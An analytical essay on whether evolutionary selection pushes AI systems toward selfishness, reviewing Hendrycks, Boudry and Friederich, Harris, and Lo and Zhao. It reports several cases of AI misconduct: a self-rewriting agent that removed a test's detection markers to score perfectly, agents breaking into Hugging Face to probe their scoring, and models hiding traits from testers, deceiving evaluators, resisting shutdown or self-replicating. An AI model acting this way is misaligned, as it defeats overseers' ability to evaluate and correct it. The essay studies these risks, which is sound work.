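Suppose a large population of running copies, half of model X and half of model Y, interacts in pairs. Relatedness, r, is the probability that an X has an X as its partner minus the probability that a Y does. Offspring are the further copies that operators start. If X helps its partner and Y does not, and each act of help leaves the helper with one fewer offspring and the partner with three more, then under Hamilton's rule selection favours X when 3r is greater than 1.

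| Population | Chance that an X meets an X | Chance that a Y meets an X | Relatedness r | 3r − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half X, partners at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | −1 |
| Half X, 80% of partners of the same kind | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Half X, copies meet only their own kind | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |
| All X | 100% | there are no Y's | undefined | undefined |

In the first row, X's share of the population falls even though each X has hundreds of thousands of exact duplicates, which make up half the population. Copies of both models receive help half the time, which adds 1.5 offspring on average, but only copies of X lose offspring by helping. In the third row, X spreads because copies of X help only each other.

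When all the copies are X, relatedness is undefined, because the covariance and variance in its formula are both zero. If every copy helps, each ends up with two more offspring, but X's share of the population stays at 100%, as it would if no copy helped. Selection within this population therefore cannot explain why X behaves as it does. The explanation has to come from X's training or from an earlier contest with other models.

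Helping can also decline even among nearly identical systems. If a developer releases a version of X that differs only in giving no help, and operators mix the two versions at random, the new version's share grows, as Y's does in the first row.

Clones in nature can evolve cooperation, as the cells of an animal's body have, but each body competes with others whose cells carry different genes. AI copies would be in a similar position if operators deployed competing teams, some entirely of model X and others entirely of model Y, and started more copies of the model whose teams did better. Relatedness within teams would then be one, and a model could spread because its copies helped one another. Identical copies may also cooperate simply because their developer trained the model to do so, so their cooperation is not necessarily an evolved trait.

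## The argument that competition will make AI selfish

Developers and operators still decide which AI systems to copy and which to retire. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, doubts that their control will protect people. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will increasingly determine those decisions, and that the AI systems that spread most will tend to be selfish.

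### From variation to selfishness

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as sending emails or running code. Hendrycks's case that future agents will be selfish has six premises:

1. AI systems vary.
2. New systems resemble earlier ones.
3. Some variants spread faster than others.
4. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
5. The mechanisms that sustain altruism in nature will not make AIs protect humans.
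6. Competition will stop developers from overriding selection.

The first three are his version of Lewontin's conditions. He expects many different agents, because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. In one of his scenarios, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less responsible companies tell theirs not to get caught.

Hendrycks's second condition, retention, is easy to meet. A new AI meets it if developers make it by modifying an earlier model, if it imitates earlier models, or even if developers train it from scratch with the same designs and data. He says retention doesn't require reproduction, because the Price equation needs only some similarity between one set of things and the next. He is right about the equation, which also covers a shopper's choice of apples. But because the equation is so general, we can't use it to predict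 whether selection will build up a trait over many rounds.

Traits that could help an AI spread include being useful, merely seeming useful, being hard to switch off, and acquiring resources. Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so built into daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to remain in use.

Hendrycks defines selfishness as behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. Infanticide accounts for an estimated quarter of cub deaths, and a gene for sparing all cubs would soon disappear. The definition is very broad when applied to AI. Hendrycks counts a system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, or if people grow too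 fond of it to delete it.

He then considers why animals and people are often kind to one another, and whether the same reasons would apply between AIs and humans:

- Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and highly capable AIs would gain little from humans.
- Kin selection favours help to relatives, and humans are not relatives of AIs.
- Group selection favours groups whose members cooperate, but a group of AIs would do better without humans once humans add nothing to it.
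- Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, if those truths are good for humans, and if AIs act on them.

The last premise is that competition can push the people in charge to give AIs more autonomy despite the risks. Hendrycks imagines wartime commanders who expect a 10% chance of losing control of their AI weapons if they give the weapons more autonomy, and a 100% chance of defeat if they refuse while the enemy goes ahead. They may well take the risk. Companies face milder versions of this choice whenever a rival saves money by removing human checks. AI generations can also be very short, so he expects selection to act far faster on AIs than on animals.

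Hendrycks doesn't think this outcome is inevitable. He recommends built-in checks that block harmful actions, groups of AIs that restrain any AI seeking power, regulation, and international cooperation to reduce the competition.

### Kin selection between humans and AIs

Hendrycks reverses Hamilton's rule, writing that kin selection requires the ratio of cost to benefit to be greater than relatedness, when it has to be smaller. He also treats relatedness as overall similarity when he says that humans are more closely related to cows than to AIs.

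Even with these mistakes corrected, kin selection does not protect humans. Relatedness depends on whether help reaches other carriers of the trait, and humans do not carry an AI's weights. Hamilton's rule therefore multiplies the benefit to a human by zero, and selection works against any help that reduces an AI's number of copies without gaining it any in return.

However, helping people often does lead to more copies of the assistant that helps. If operators start more copies of an assistant because it is helpful, helping does not reduce its number of copies overall and can spread without any relatedness. Hendrycks's point about reciprocity covers this case, but only while humans have something to offer, which at present is the computers and the decision to run the file.

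His expectation that AIs will favour one another also depends on whom they help. Kin selection would make them nepotistic only if their help went disproportionately to their own kind, and similarity alone doesn't ensure that. In the earlier example of models X and Y, exact copies met partners at random, so relatedness was zero and helping declined.

### Four meanings of "fitness"

Hendrycks defines an AI's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, but he uses the word for several things:

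| Part of the argument | What fitness amounts to there |
|---|---|
| Conditions for selection | How fast a variant spreads through copying or imitation |
| Comparison with web browsers and other products | Downloads, sales and imitation by rivals |
| Comparison of AIs with humans | Speed, memory and ability to do people's jobs |
| Conclusion | Influence over the world |

A model can spread more widely than another and still have less influence. If a single copy of one model manages a country's power grid while a million copies of another write advertisements, the first has more influence even though the second has spread further. Evidence that a trait helps a model spread therefore doesn't by itself show that the most influential models will have it.

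Comparing AIs with humans moves the argument further from evolutionary fitness. Relative fitness compares members of one population, and a worker who loses a job to an AI has lost income, not offspring. Hendrycks likens AIs to an invasive species, which better describes what he fears. But an invasive species can displace others without evolving. The rabbits in Australia could have crowded out native animals even if they had all been genetically identical.

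Hendrycks is therefore making two claims. The first is that selfish AIs will displace other AIs, which requires Lewontin's conditions to hold. The second, which gives the paper its title, is that AIs will displace humans. This could happen without selection among AIs if people kept handing over decisions to systems that outperformed them.

Fitness can mean the same thing throughout the first claim, such as the number of further copies that operators start. The first three premises then hold. The fourth holds only if operators start more copies of selfish systems than of others, that is, if the selection term in the Price equation is positive for selfishness. Lewontin's conditions do not determine whether this term is positive or negative.

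### Who does the selecting

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich base their reply on this gap. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but consider it a marginal case on Godfrey-Smith's dimensions, for three main reasons.

Developers borrow from one another, so their models' lines of descent mix. Boudry and Friederich think this weakens natural selection. It does weaken selection between lines of models, as in the earlier example where borrowing halved the difference between two developers' models in every generation. This is less true of selection on a behaviour, which can spread faster when everyone borrows.

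Developers also make large planned changes. They can replace a whole design because they partly understand what the new one will do, whereas evolution in nature mostly proceeds by small variations.

Most importantly, people choose which AI systems reproduce. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. A dog that attacks a person is likely to die or at least to leave no puppies. AI is domesticated in the same sense. GPT-5 exists because OpenAI's staff decided to build a successor to GPT-4, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and copied itself.

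Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He needs only the minimal sense to show that AIs undergo natural selection, but his evidence that it produces selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces.

They also separate two senses of "selfish". One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate people into breeding more cocker spaniels by giving the dogs floppy ears and soft fur. This metaphor, which Richard Dawkins made famous, fits any gene that spreads, but it does not make the dog selfish. Hendrycks's definition can cause the same confusion, because an AI that spreads by pleasing its users spreads its own information, just as the spaniel spreads its genes.

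Hendrycks anticipates part of this reply in an appendix, where he says that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect that pressure more than their values. On this broader definition, nearly all commercial AI development is natural selection. But broadening the definition weakens the argument that selection will make AI selfish. Dairy farmers also compete, for example, and they have bred placid cows. We still need to know which traits make an AI more competitive.

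### Aeroplanes and reactors

Boudry and Friederich use the history of two dangerous technologies to argue that competition need not erode safety. Airlines compete for passengers, yet flying has become much safer, thanks to better engineering, regulation and passengers' demand for safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures at the airline, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

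Nuclear power has become one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although critics once predicted that rival operators would cut corners. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a plain-language version of the paper, attributes much of this trend to public fear of radiation.

In both industries, a serious failure is hard to hide and expensive for whoever caused it. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition is safe only where customers, regulators or courts punish danger. They also discuss two ways AI differs from these industries.

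AI has far more uses than a reactor, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known kinds of failure. Boudry and Friederich reply that these uses will bring many different tests, none of which favours selfishness. AI systems are also opaque, and their developers often cannot predict what they will do. But breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They sometimes got nasty surprises, such as poisonous potato varieties, but these showed no trend towards selfishness.

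The replies rebut Hendrycks's argument more successfully than they show that AI will become safe. Buyers soon find out if a potato is poisonous, but an AI's fault may take years to appear, or may harm people who never bought the product. In those cases the market would do little to remove it.

Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred some dogs for aggression, and some of these attack their owners. An army could likewise breed AI weapons to be as lethal as it wanted, and they would still count as domesticated because people would control their reproduction.

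### Choosing what nobody wants

Dogs became docile because breeders could recognise docility and valued it. But people can also select for a trait they would reject if they saw it clearly, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it very sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The training had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

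OpenAI made the same kind of error in its checks before release. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the positive results.

Hendrycks predicted in 2023 that rewarding AIs for answers people like would produce models that tell users what they want to hear, and the episode supports him on this point. It also weakens any assumption that controlling reproduction means controlling traits, because OpenAI controlled every step and still released a model it did not want.

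The case also supports Boudry and Friederich. The fault was obvious to users within days, and OpenAI removed it. Flattery is not a drive for dominance, either. Sycophancy spread briefly because it pleased the people doing the selecting, and they could select against it once they noticed. The case therefore gives most reason to worry about faults that are pleasant and hard to notice.

### Traits that hide from selectors

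Hendrycks expects some AIs to behave well only under observation. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that lowered their emissions during official tests, and an AI could similarly recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Human societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations, and he argues that both persist because some people are selfish only when they can get away with it.

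Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI that understood its situation would try to subvert its own domestication. But they consider the argument close to circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness from selectors must already be selfish. Evolution could explain the selfishness only if deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and responding. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

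The charge of circularity works against deliberate concealment, but selection can favour hidden traits without any intention to hide. A harmful trait may first arise from a flaw in training. If testers then discard every system in which they can see it, the systems that remain are those in which it does not show. The filter in the owl experiments had a similar effect. (Harris's mathematical result on deception, in the next section, addresses the question formally.)

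The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks offered only verbal arguments, even though biology and economics have plenty of models. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a model with two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least initially, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. He doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, any more than they want ruthless employees. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which reward someone for acting in another's interest. If AIs shirked completely, people would stop investing in them, and those AIs would have no successors.

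GPT-4o shows that an AI can please people without serving their interests, so the first assumption is less reassuring than it sounds. But Cowen is right to ask for a formal model, because we can't tell from a verbal argument whether users favor a harmful trait more strongly than testers select against it.

A simplified, made-up example includes both effects. Suppose a harmful trait pleases users and so gives a model 20% more successors than ordinary models have, but testers catch and discard a share d of the models with the trait in each generation. The number of models with the trait is then multiplied by 1.2 × (1 − d) each generation, while the number of ordinary models stays the same. The trait declines if testers catch more than one in six of the models that have it.

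Now suppose that 100 models have the trait. In 90 of them it is easy to see, and testers catch half of these in each generation. In the other 10 it is hard to see, and testers catch only 5%. Successors inherit both the trait and how visible it is.

| Generation | Easy to see | Hard to see | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 19 | 15 | 34 |
| 6 | 4 | 22 | 26 |
| 12 | 0 | 48 | 48 |
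| 18 | 0 | 106 | 106 |

For six generations the trait becomes rarer, so the testing seems to be working. By then most of the remaining cases are hard to detect, and the total starts to rise, even though no model has tried to deceive anyone.

Boudry and Friederich's objection still applies, because the calculation leaves out any improvement in testing. If testers learned to catch one in five of the hard cases, the trait would decline again. Eighteen generations of large commercial models would also take many years, though small programs built around a model can go through that many in a day. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much users reward a harmful trait and how often testers catch it, both of which can be measured.

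### Whether AI could go feral

A domesticated animal goes feral when it escapes and breeds without human control. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that something similar could happen to AIs. If AIs copied themselves without supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they could evolve into agents that seek dominance and resist anyone trying to switch them off.

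They add that an AI that escaped human control would not necessarily evolve by blind selection. If it could redesign itself, it might plan its own evolution, much as a breeder plans a herd's. The Darwinian argument for selfishness would then not apply, but the AI's criteria could be as bad for people as blind selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), consider feral evolution a nearer prospect. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. In his Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction as similar to his own but rejects the alarm. He discusses Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's objections to the comparison with domestic animals in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*.

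HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from the authors' side, objects that breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that do not affect human control. Breeding a cow to give more milk, for example, does not make it better at escaping. Developers, however, select AIs for cognitive ability, which may help them escape control. Boudry answers that people have bred ever stronger chess programs for decades without finding them harder to control. But chess skill does not help a program get out of a computer, as programming skill could. Greater ability may not create a wish to escape, as Boudry says, but it makes an escape more likely to succeed if something else prompts one.

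Müller and colleagues also object that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and later users may select for engagement, for evading filters or for carrying out attacks. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers with different preferences bred the crops of the Middle Ages. People still do the selecting when there are many of them, and their differing aims make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one type. He accepts that some people will breed harmful systems, just as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be as addictive as possible. Cigarettes are a useful contrast to his examples of aviation and nuclear power, because customers kept buying a product that harmed them.

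They also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which programming agents rewrite their own code and the better ones produce further versions. Müller and colleagues regard it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He contrasts it with Tierra, an older simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved without anyone selecting for them.

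In a later reply, *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry denies that today's models deceive in the biological sense. A moth benefits from false markings because moths that fool predators leave more young. He says that a deployed model's future spread does not depend at all on whether it deceives anyone. This is too strong. OpenAI used people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers to train a later version, so a misleading answer that pleased users could have influenced that version, although this feedback is weaker and less direct than the moth's.

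The two sides are close on feral AI. Boudry thinks that some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect attempts to destroy such agents would select for those hardest to destroy, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. He expects obedient AIs to help hunt down feral ones in a long contest like the one between antivirus software and computer viruses, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

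This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because many parasites need living hosts to spread, while a feral AI would need computers and electricity, and would depend on people only as long as people were needed to supply them. One of Boudry's readers offers a better reason for hope. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are friendlier than wolves because they descend from animals that people bred. AIs that escaped might likewise keep much of their trained docility, at least until selection removed it.

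### Who controls reproduction now

People still make the main decisions about AI reproduction, but AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind it. It also measures only who does the work, not who decides which model to build. But if supervisors approve proposals they no longer have time to examine, the AI's preferences could shape the next model even though people formally choose it.

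An AI would gain control of its reproduction more directly if it copied itself onto computers outside its operator's control. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models in controlled settings on separate tasks that self-replication would involve. Models became much better at these tasks between 2023 and 2025. The institute did not find that they could reliably complete the whole process under realistic conditions, though stronger models have appeared since.

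In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. One commenter on Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* regards this as proof that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack, seemingly mainly to find out how the evaluation was scoring them. OpenAI had lost control of its agents' actions, but feral evolution would also require the agents to start copies of themselves that kept running, inherited the agents' differences and made further copies.

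## Mathematical models of AI systems that design their successors

Cowen had complained that the case for selfish AI lacked a formal model, and several appeared in 2026. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies programs that write their own successors. In its model, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, but not what those descendants are like.

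### Programs on a branching tree

Mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, so a population can return to an earlier genotype. But a program that designs its successor may produce one that has little in common with it, and one terabyte of memory can hold any of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs. Harris therefore assumes that no program ever appears twice, and arranges the programs on an infinite tree that branches from a single starting program.

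Each program has two fixed properties:

- the probability that it proposes each possible successor, which depends only on how the program runs
- its fitness, which is the amount of computing that people allot to its descendants for each unit it used itself

A program with a fitness of 3 passes on three units of computing for every unit it had, and its successors share these units in proportion to their probabilities. People might set a program's fitness by how well it does its jobs, or by talking to it and forming a judgement.

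Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, perhaps because P is good at its job and bad at designing programs. Program Q and all its descendants have a fitness of 1.5. P and Q each start with one unit of computing.

| Generation | P's line | Q's line | Q's share | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 33% | 1.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.25 | 43% | 1.21 |
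| 3 | 3 | 3.375 | 53% | 1.26 |
| 10 | 3 | 57.7 | 95% | 1.48 |

P's line triples once and never grows again. Q's line overtakes it in the third generation and then dominates the population, much as the slow, robust type overtook the fragile one in the earlier mutation example.

Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent. Let f₀ be a program's own fitness, f₁ the mean fitness of its successors, f₂ the mean fitness of their successors, and so on. The lineage exponent is the value that

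(f₀ × f₁ × … × fₛ₋₁)^(1/s)

approaches as the number of generations s becomes large. For Q it is 1.5. For P the expression is 3 after one generation, 1.44 after three and 1.12 after ten, and it approaches 1. The lineage exponent is a geometric mean across generations, but within each generation it uses the ordinary average over all the line's members. One bad generation therefore does more damage than one bad branch.

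If one line's exponent is higher than another's, the first line takes over. One line can also take over when the exponents are equal. In Harris's example, one line's fitness is always 1, and the other's is slightly below 1 but gets ever closer to it. Both have an exponent of 1, yet the second line's share shrinks to nothing.

A program's exponent can never be higher than its ancestor's, because its descendants are also the ancestor's descendants. Harris illustrates this with a tree on which each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit. The starting program has a fitness of 1, the first step changes fitness by a half, the next by a quarter, and so on. A line that goes up at every step approaches 2. A line that goes up and then down has a fitness of 1.25, which is higher than the starting program's, but its descendants can never pass 1.5. Its share therefore falls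 to zero, as does the share of every line in which a program has designed a less fit successor.

### Why fitness can fall, and what locking adds

In the table, mean fitness drops from 2.25 to 1.17 in one generation and never recovers. The Price equation splits this change into two parts. Selection raises the mean by 0.25, because P gets more computing than Q, but transmission lowers it by 1.33, because P's successors are much less fit than P. Fisher's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that offspring have their parent's fitness, which nothing on Harris's tree guarantees. In his simplest case, each program has only one possible successor, and fitness can take any sequence of values along the chain, including one that falls to zero.

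Harris notes that a capable program might need to design worse ones for a time to succeed later, so a rule that forbade every decline might block the best lines of descent.

He first assumes only that every program has at least some fixed chance of proposing a successor no less fit than itself. If that chance is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, the starting program's lineage exponent must be at least 10% of 2, or 0.2. This guarantee is weak because a lineage with an exponent of 0.2 loses four fifths of its computing every generation. Under this assumption, mean fitness can also rise and fall forever.

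The stronger condition, locking, requires every program to have at least a fixed chance of leaving a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If P leaves a locked copy 10% of the time, 0.3 of its three units go to that copy in the first generation. The copy's line then triples every generation and reaches 8.1 units by the fourth, when Q's line has 5.1. If the chance were 0.1%, the copy's line would take ten generations to overtake Q's.

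Harris proves that if locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value. To illustrate the proof, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2, the chance of a locked copy is 10%, and we choose a threshold slightly below 2, such as 1.9.

1. Locked programs with a fitness above 1.9 keep it forever, so their computing grows more than 1.9-fold every generation.
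2. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less grow at most 1.9-fold.
3. Unlocked programs above 1.9 may grow almost 2-fold, but at least 10% of that growth goes to their locked copies, which belong to the group in step 1. They add at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units to the rest of the population for each unit they have.
4. Everything outside the group in step 1 therefore grows at most 1.9-fold, and its share shrinks towards zero.

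The same argument works for any threshold below 2, so almost all computing power eventually goes to programs whose fitness is as close to 2 as one likes.

Those programs are also locked. Under the theorem's conditions, the share of computing that goes to programs still designing anything new tends to zero. A developer can store a model's weights indefinitely, but a locked copy keeps its fitness only if people keep giving it the same multiple of computing, however much their needs change. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4o suggests that developers do not behave this way.

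The result fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so fit that it outweighs all earlier locked copies, while most of its own successors are useless. If the chance of a locked copy is 10%, nearly 90% of the population can have zero fitness, and this can happen repeatedly while mean fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

### Usefulness and deception

In this model, a program's fitness is the amount of computing it receives, which may differ from its usefulness to people. Harris lets usefulness vary among programs of the same fitness and adds up the usefulness of all running programs, weighted by their shares. If the average usefulness at each fitness level changes smoothly with fitness and has finite limits, this total converges to the average usefulness of programs at the highest fitness. This result is reassuring only if the fittest programs are useful. If people give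 the most computing to flattering programs, the total converges to the usefulness of a maximally flattering program.

A single catastrophic program can make this result fail. Suppose ordinary programs each contribute 1 unit of usefulness and a program with zero fitness does a million units of harm. If one program in a thousand is harmful, average usefulness is about −999. If one in a billion is, the average rises to about 0.999. Convergence restores the average here because the harm is finite. If the harm has no limit, expected usefulness can remain infinitely negative even as the share of such programs approaches zero.

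Averages of this kind also understate irreversible harm. If each generation has a 1% chance of producing a program that causes a permanent disaster, the chance of avoiding one for 100 generations is about 37%, regardless of mean fitness.

In Harris's model of deception, a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from being capable and what it gains from deceiving the people who evaluate it. Capability and deception vary independently, and successors inherit or change each separately. If capability can contribute at most 5 and deception at most 2, the highest possible fitness is 7, which requires the maximum of both. Since locking makes fitness converge to its maximum, the population becomes maximally capable and maximally deceptive. A fully capable but honest line, with a fitness of 5, would fall from half the population to about 3% in ten generations when competing with a line whose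 fitness is 7.

As in the earlier example of easy and hard cases, no program has to want to deceive anyone. But the theorem assumes that deception increases fitness. If evaluators caught deceivers so often that deception reduced the average amount of computing a program received, the same mathematics would imply that selection favours honesty.

It also matters that the two traits are independent. If deception took effort away from useful work, the choice might be between a program with a capability of 5 and no deception and one with a capability of 4 and deception worth 2. The deceptive program would win by 6 to 5, and people would end up with programs that were both less capable and more deceptive.

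### Replacing judges with tests

Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, because a program gains nothing by deceiving people if their opinions do not affect its fitness. He accepts that programs might still get high scores in unintended ways, but argues that this would not specifically favor programs that deceive human evaluators.

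The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a self-rewriting agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test used to detect it. No human judged the agent, but anyone who read the score would have believed that the agent had stopped making up tool use. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also probing an automated scoring system.

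Automated tests also leave out whatever nobody thought to measure. Human testers gave the warning before the sycophantic update to GPT-4o was released, and dropping human judgement would have removed that warning. Objective criteria seem safest where a result is easy to check and hard to fake, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can verify. They are a poor basis for deciding how many copies to run of a system that gives advice, because scores miss much of what matters about advice.

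Harris's other, simpler suggestion is to keep fitness bounded, which people could do by capping the computing power that any one program's descendants receive. A cap would prevent useless programs from repeatedly returning in large numbers, but it would not make the fittest programs useful.

Harris acknowledges that the model leaves out much that could change these results. In the model, AIs do not communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs to what other AIs or people do. People do not adjust either, so evaluators who discover a deception cannot change the fitness of the programs responsible. The tree also rules out merging, so each new program has exactly one parent, unlike commercial models.

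### Three speeds of adaptation

The environment in Harris's model never changes. The economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao study how quickly a population recovers after its environment changes in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, a and b. In each generation, one of the actions succeeds, and every individual that chose it leaves m offspring while the others leave none. Action a succeeds with probability p, and each lineage inherits a probability f of choosing a.

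If a succeeds, the lineage multiplies by m × f, and if b succeeds, by m × (1 − f). The growth rate is the expected logarithm of this multiple:

growth rate = ln m + p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

It is highest when f equals p, so a lineage grows fastest if it chooses each action as often as that action succeeds. This is bet hedging again. Growth regret is the growth rate that a lineage loses by having any other f:

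growth regret = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

If m = 2 and p = 0.6, a lineage with f = 0.6 has a growth rate of 0.020 and expands by about 2% a generation in the long run. A lineage with f = 0.4 has a regret of 0.081, which lowers its growth rate to −0.061, so it shrinks by about 6% a generation.

Lo and Zhao suppose that p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest still have the old one. They compare three ways of adapting:

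- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the well-adapted lineage has to outgrow the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted lineage also learns. It closes 10% of the gap between its behaviour and the best one in each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement.
- In agent-directed evolution, it first generates variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before.

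The average numbers of generations come from 200,000 simulated histories:

| Regret left | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Agent-directed, 1 variant | Agent-directed, 10 variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the adapted lineage starts out so rare. With an advantage of 8% a generation, a lineage that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs over 100 generations to become a majority. Learning doesn't require a rare lineage to spread. Regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so cutting regret to 1% of its starting value means cutting the gap to a tenth, which takes 22 generations if each closes 10% of the remaining gap.

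The ranking depends on how well the lineage learns. With these values of p, learning has to close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to beat selection in the long run. If it closes 1%, the Lamarckian population needs 223 generations to reach the 1% mark, compared with 145 for selection alone. Some of the advantage of agent-directed evolution comes from assuming that the evaluator always recognises the best variant and that every variant is an improvement, whereas real attempts at self-improvement can make a system worse.

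Lo and Zhao relax one of these assumptions by giving the evaluator the wrong target. The lineage then approaches that target as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and generating more variants only speeds this up. Its score from the evaluator improves steadily, but its true regret never reaches zero.

Selection can still correct the population, because the number of offspring depends on actual success and not on the evaluator. The correction may be very slow. If the best value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.55, the well-adapted lineage has an advantage of about 0.5% a generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half the population. If the same flawed evaluation also determined which systems people copied, selection would favour the wrong target too.

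### When better performance means more copies

An appendix to the paper matches the model's growth rate with "reproductive fitness" in biology and "performance" in AI, and growth regret with the gap from optimal performance. The match holds in the model because the successful action is by definition the one that produces offspring. In practice, a system that performs better will get more copies only if somebody decides that it should.

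The appendix also matches the number of variants with the number of offspring, but an agent that drafts ten variants and keeps one has not added ten members to its lineage. In the equations, search changes the lineage's behaviour, while the number of offspring still depends on m.

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion paper, shows how performance and growth can diverge. In its model, an AI agent can either complete its task or follow a conflicting rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, people reward all the copies that completed the task, and in the other 20% they reward all the copies that followed the rule. Rewarded copies leave further copies, and the rest leave none.

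| Policy | How often a copy succeeds | What happens to the lineage if rewarded copies leave two each |
|---|---|---|
| Always complete the task | 80% | Doubles each generation, then dies out, after five generations on average |
| Complete the task in 80% of copies, follow the rule in 20% | 68% | Grows by about 21% a generation in the long run |

A test that reported average success would rank the policy of always completing the task first, even though that policy is doomed because the copies all succeed or fail together. If each copy had its own customer, with wishes independent of the others', a lineage following that policy would multiply by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 every generation and beat any mixture. If all copies have the same outcome in half of the generations, the best share for the task is 88%.

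The two measures also agree in what Brennan and colleagues call a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only finished tasks. There, the policy of always completing the task scores highest and leaves the most copies. The measures can disagree when people then release the system into a setting that sometimes rewards conduct. Better performance therefore leads to more descendants if operators copy systems according to their scores, if the scores cover what operators will later care about, and if copies fail independently. Identical copies of one model are likely to violate the last condition fairly often, because they share the same flaws.

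A lineage that grows faster does not necessarily behave better. In the example, the fastest-growing lineage breaks the rule in 80% of its copies because people reward breaking it that often. If people never rewarded breaking the rule, the fastest-growing lineage would never break it. Brennan and colleagues accept that bad rewards would shape an agent just as effectively as good ones.

### Help after a shared failure

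Dying out is less final for software than for animals, because people can restart an AI model from a stored file. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this fact. Copies that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once, and their later numbers depend on which ones people restore. "Aligned" copies spend some of their resources on helping people, while "self-directed" copies spend everything on their own replication.

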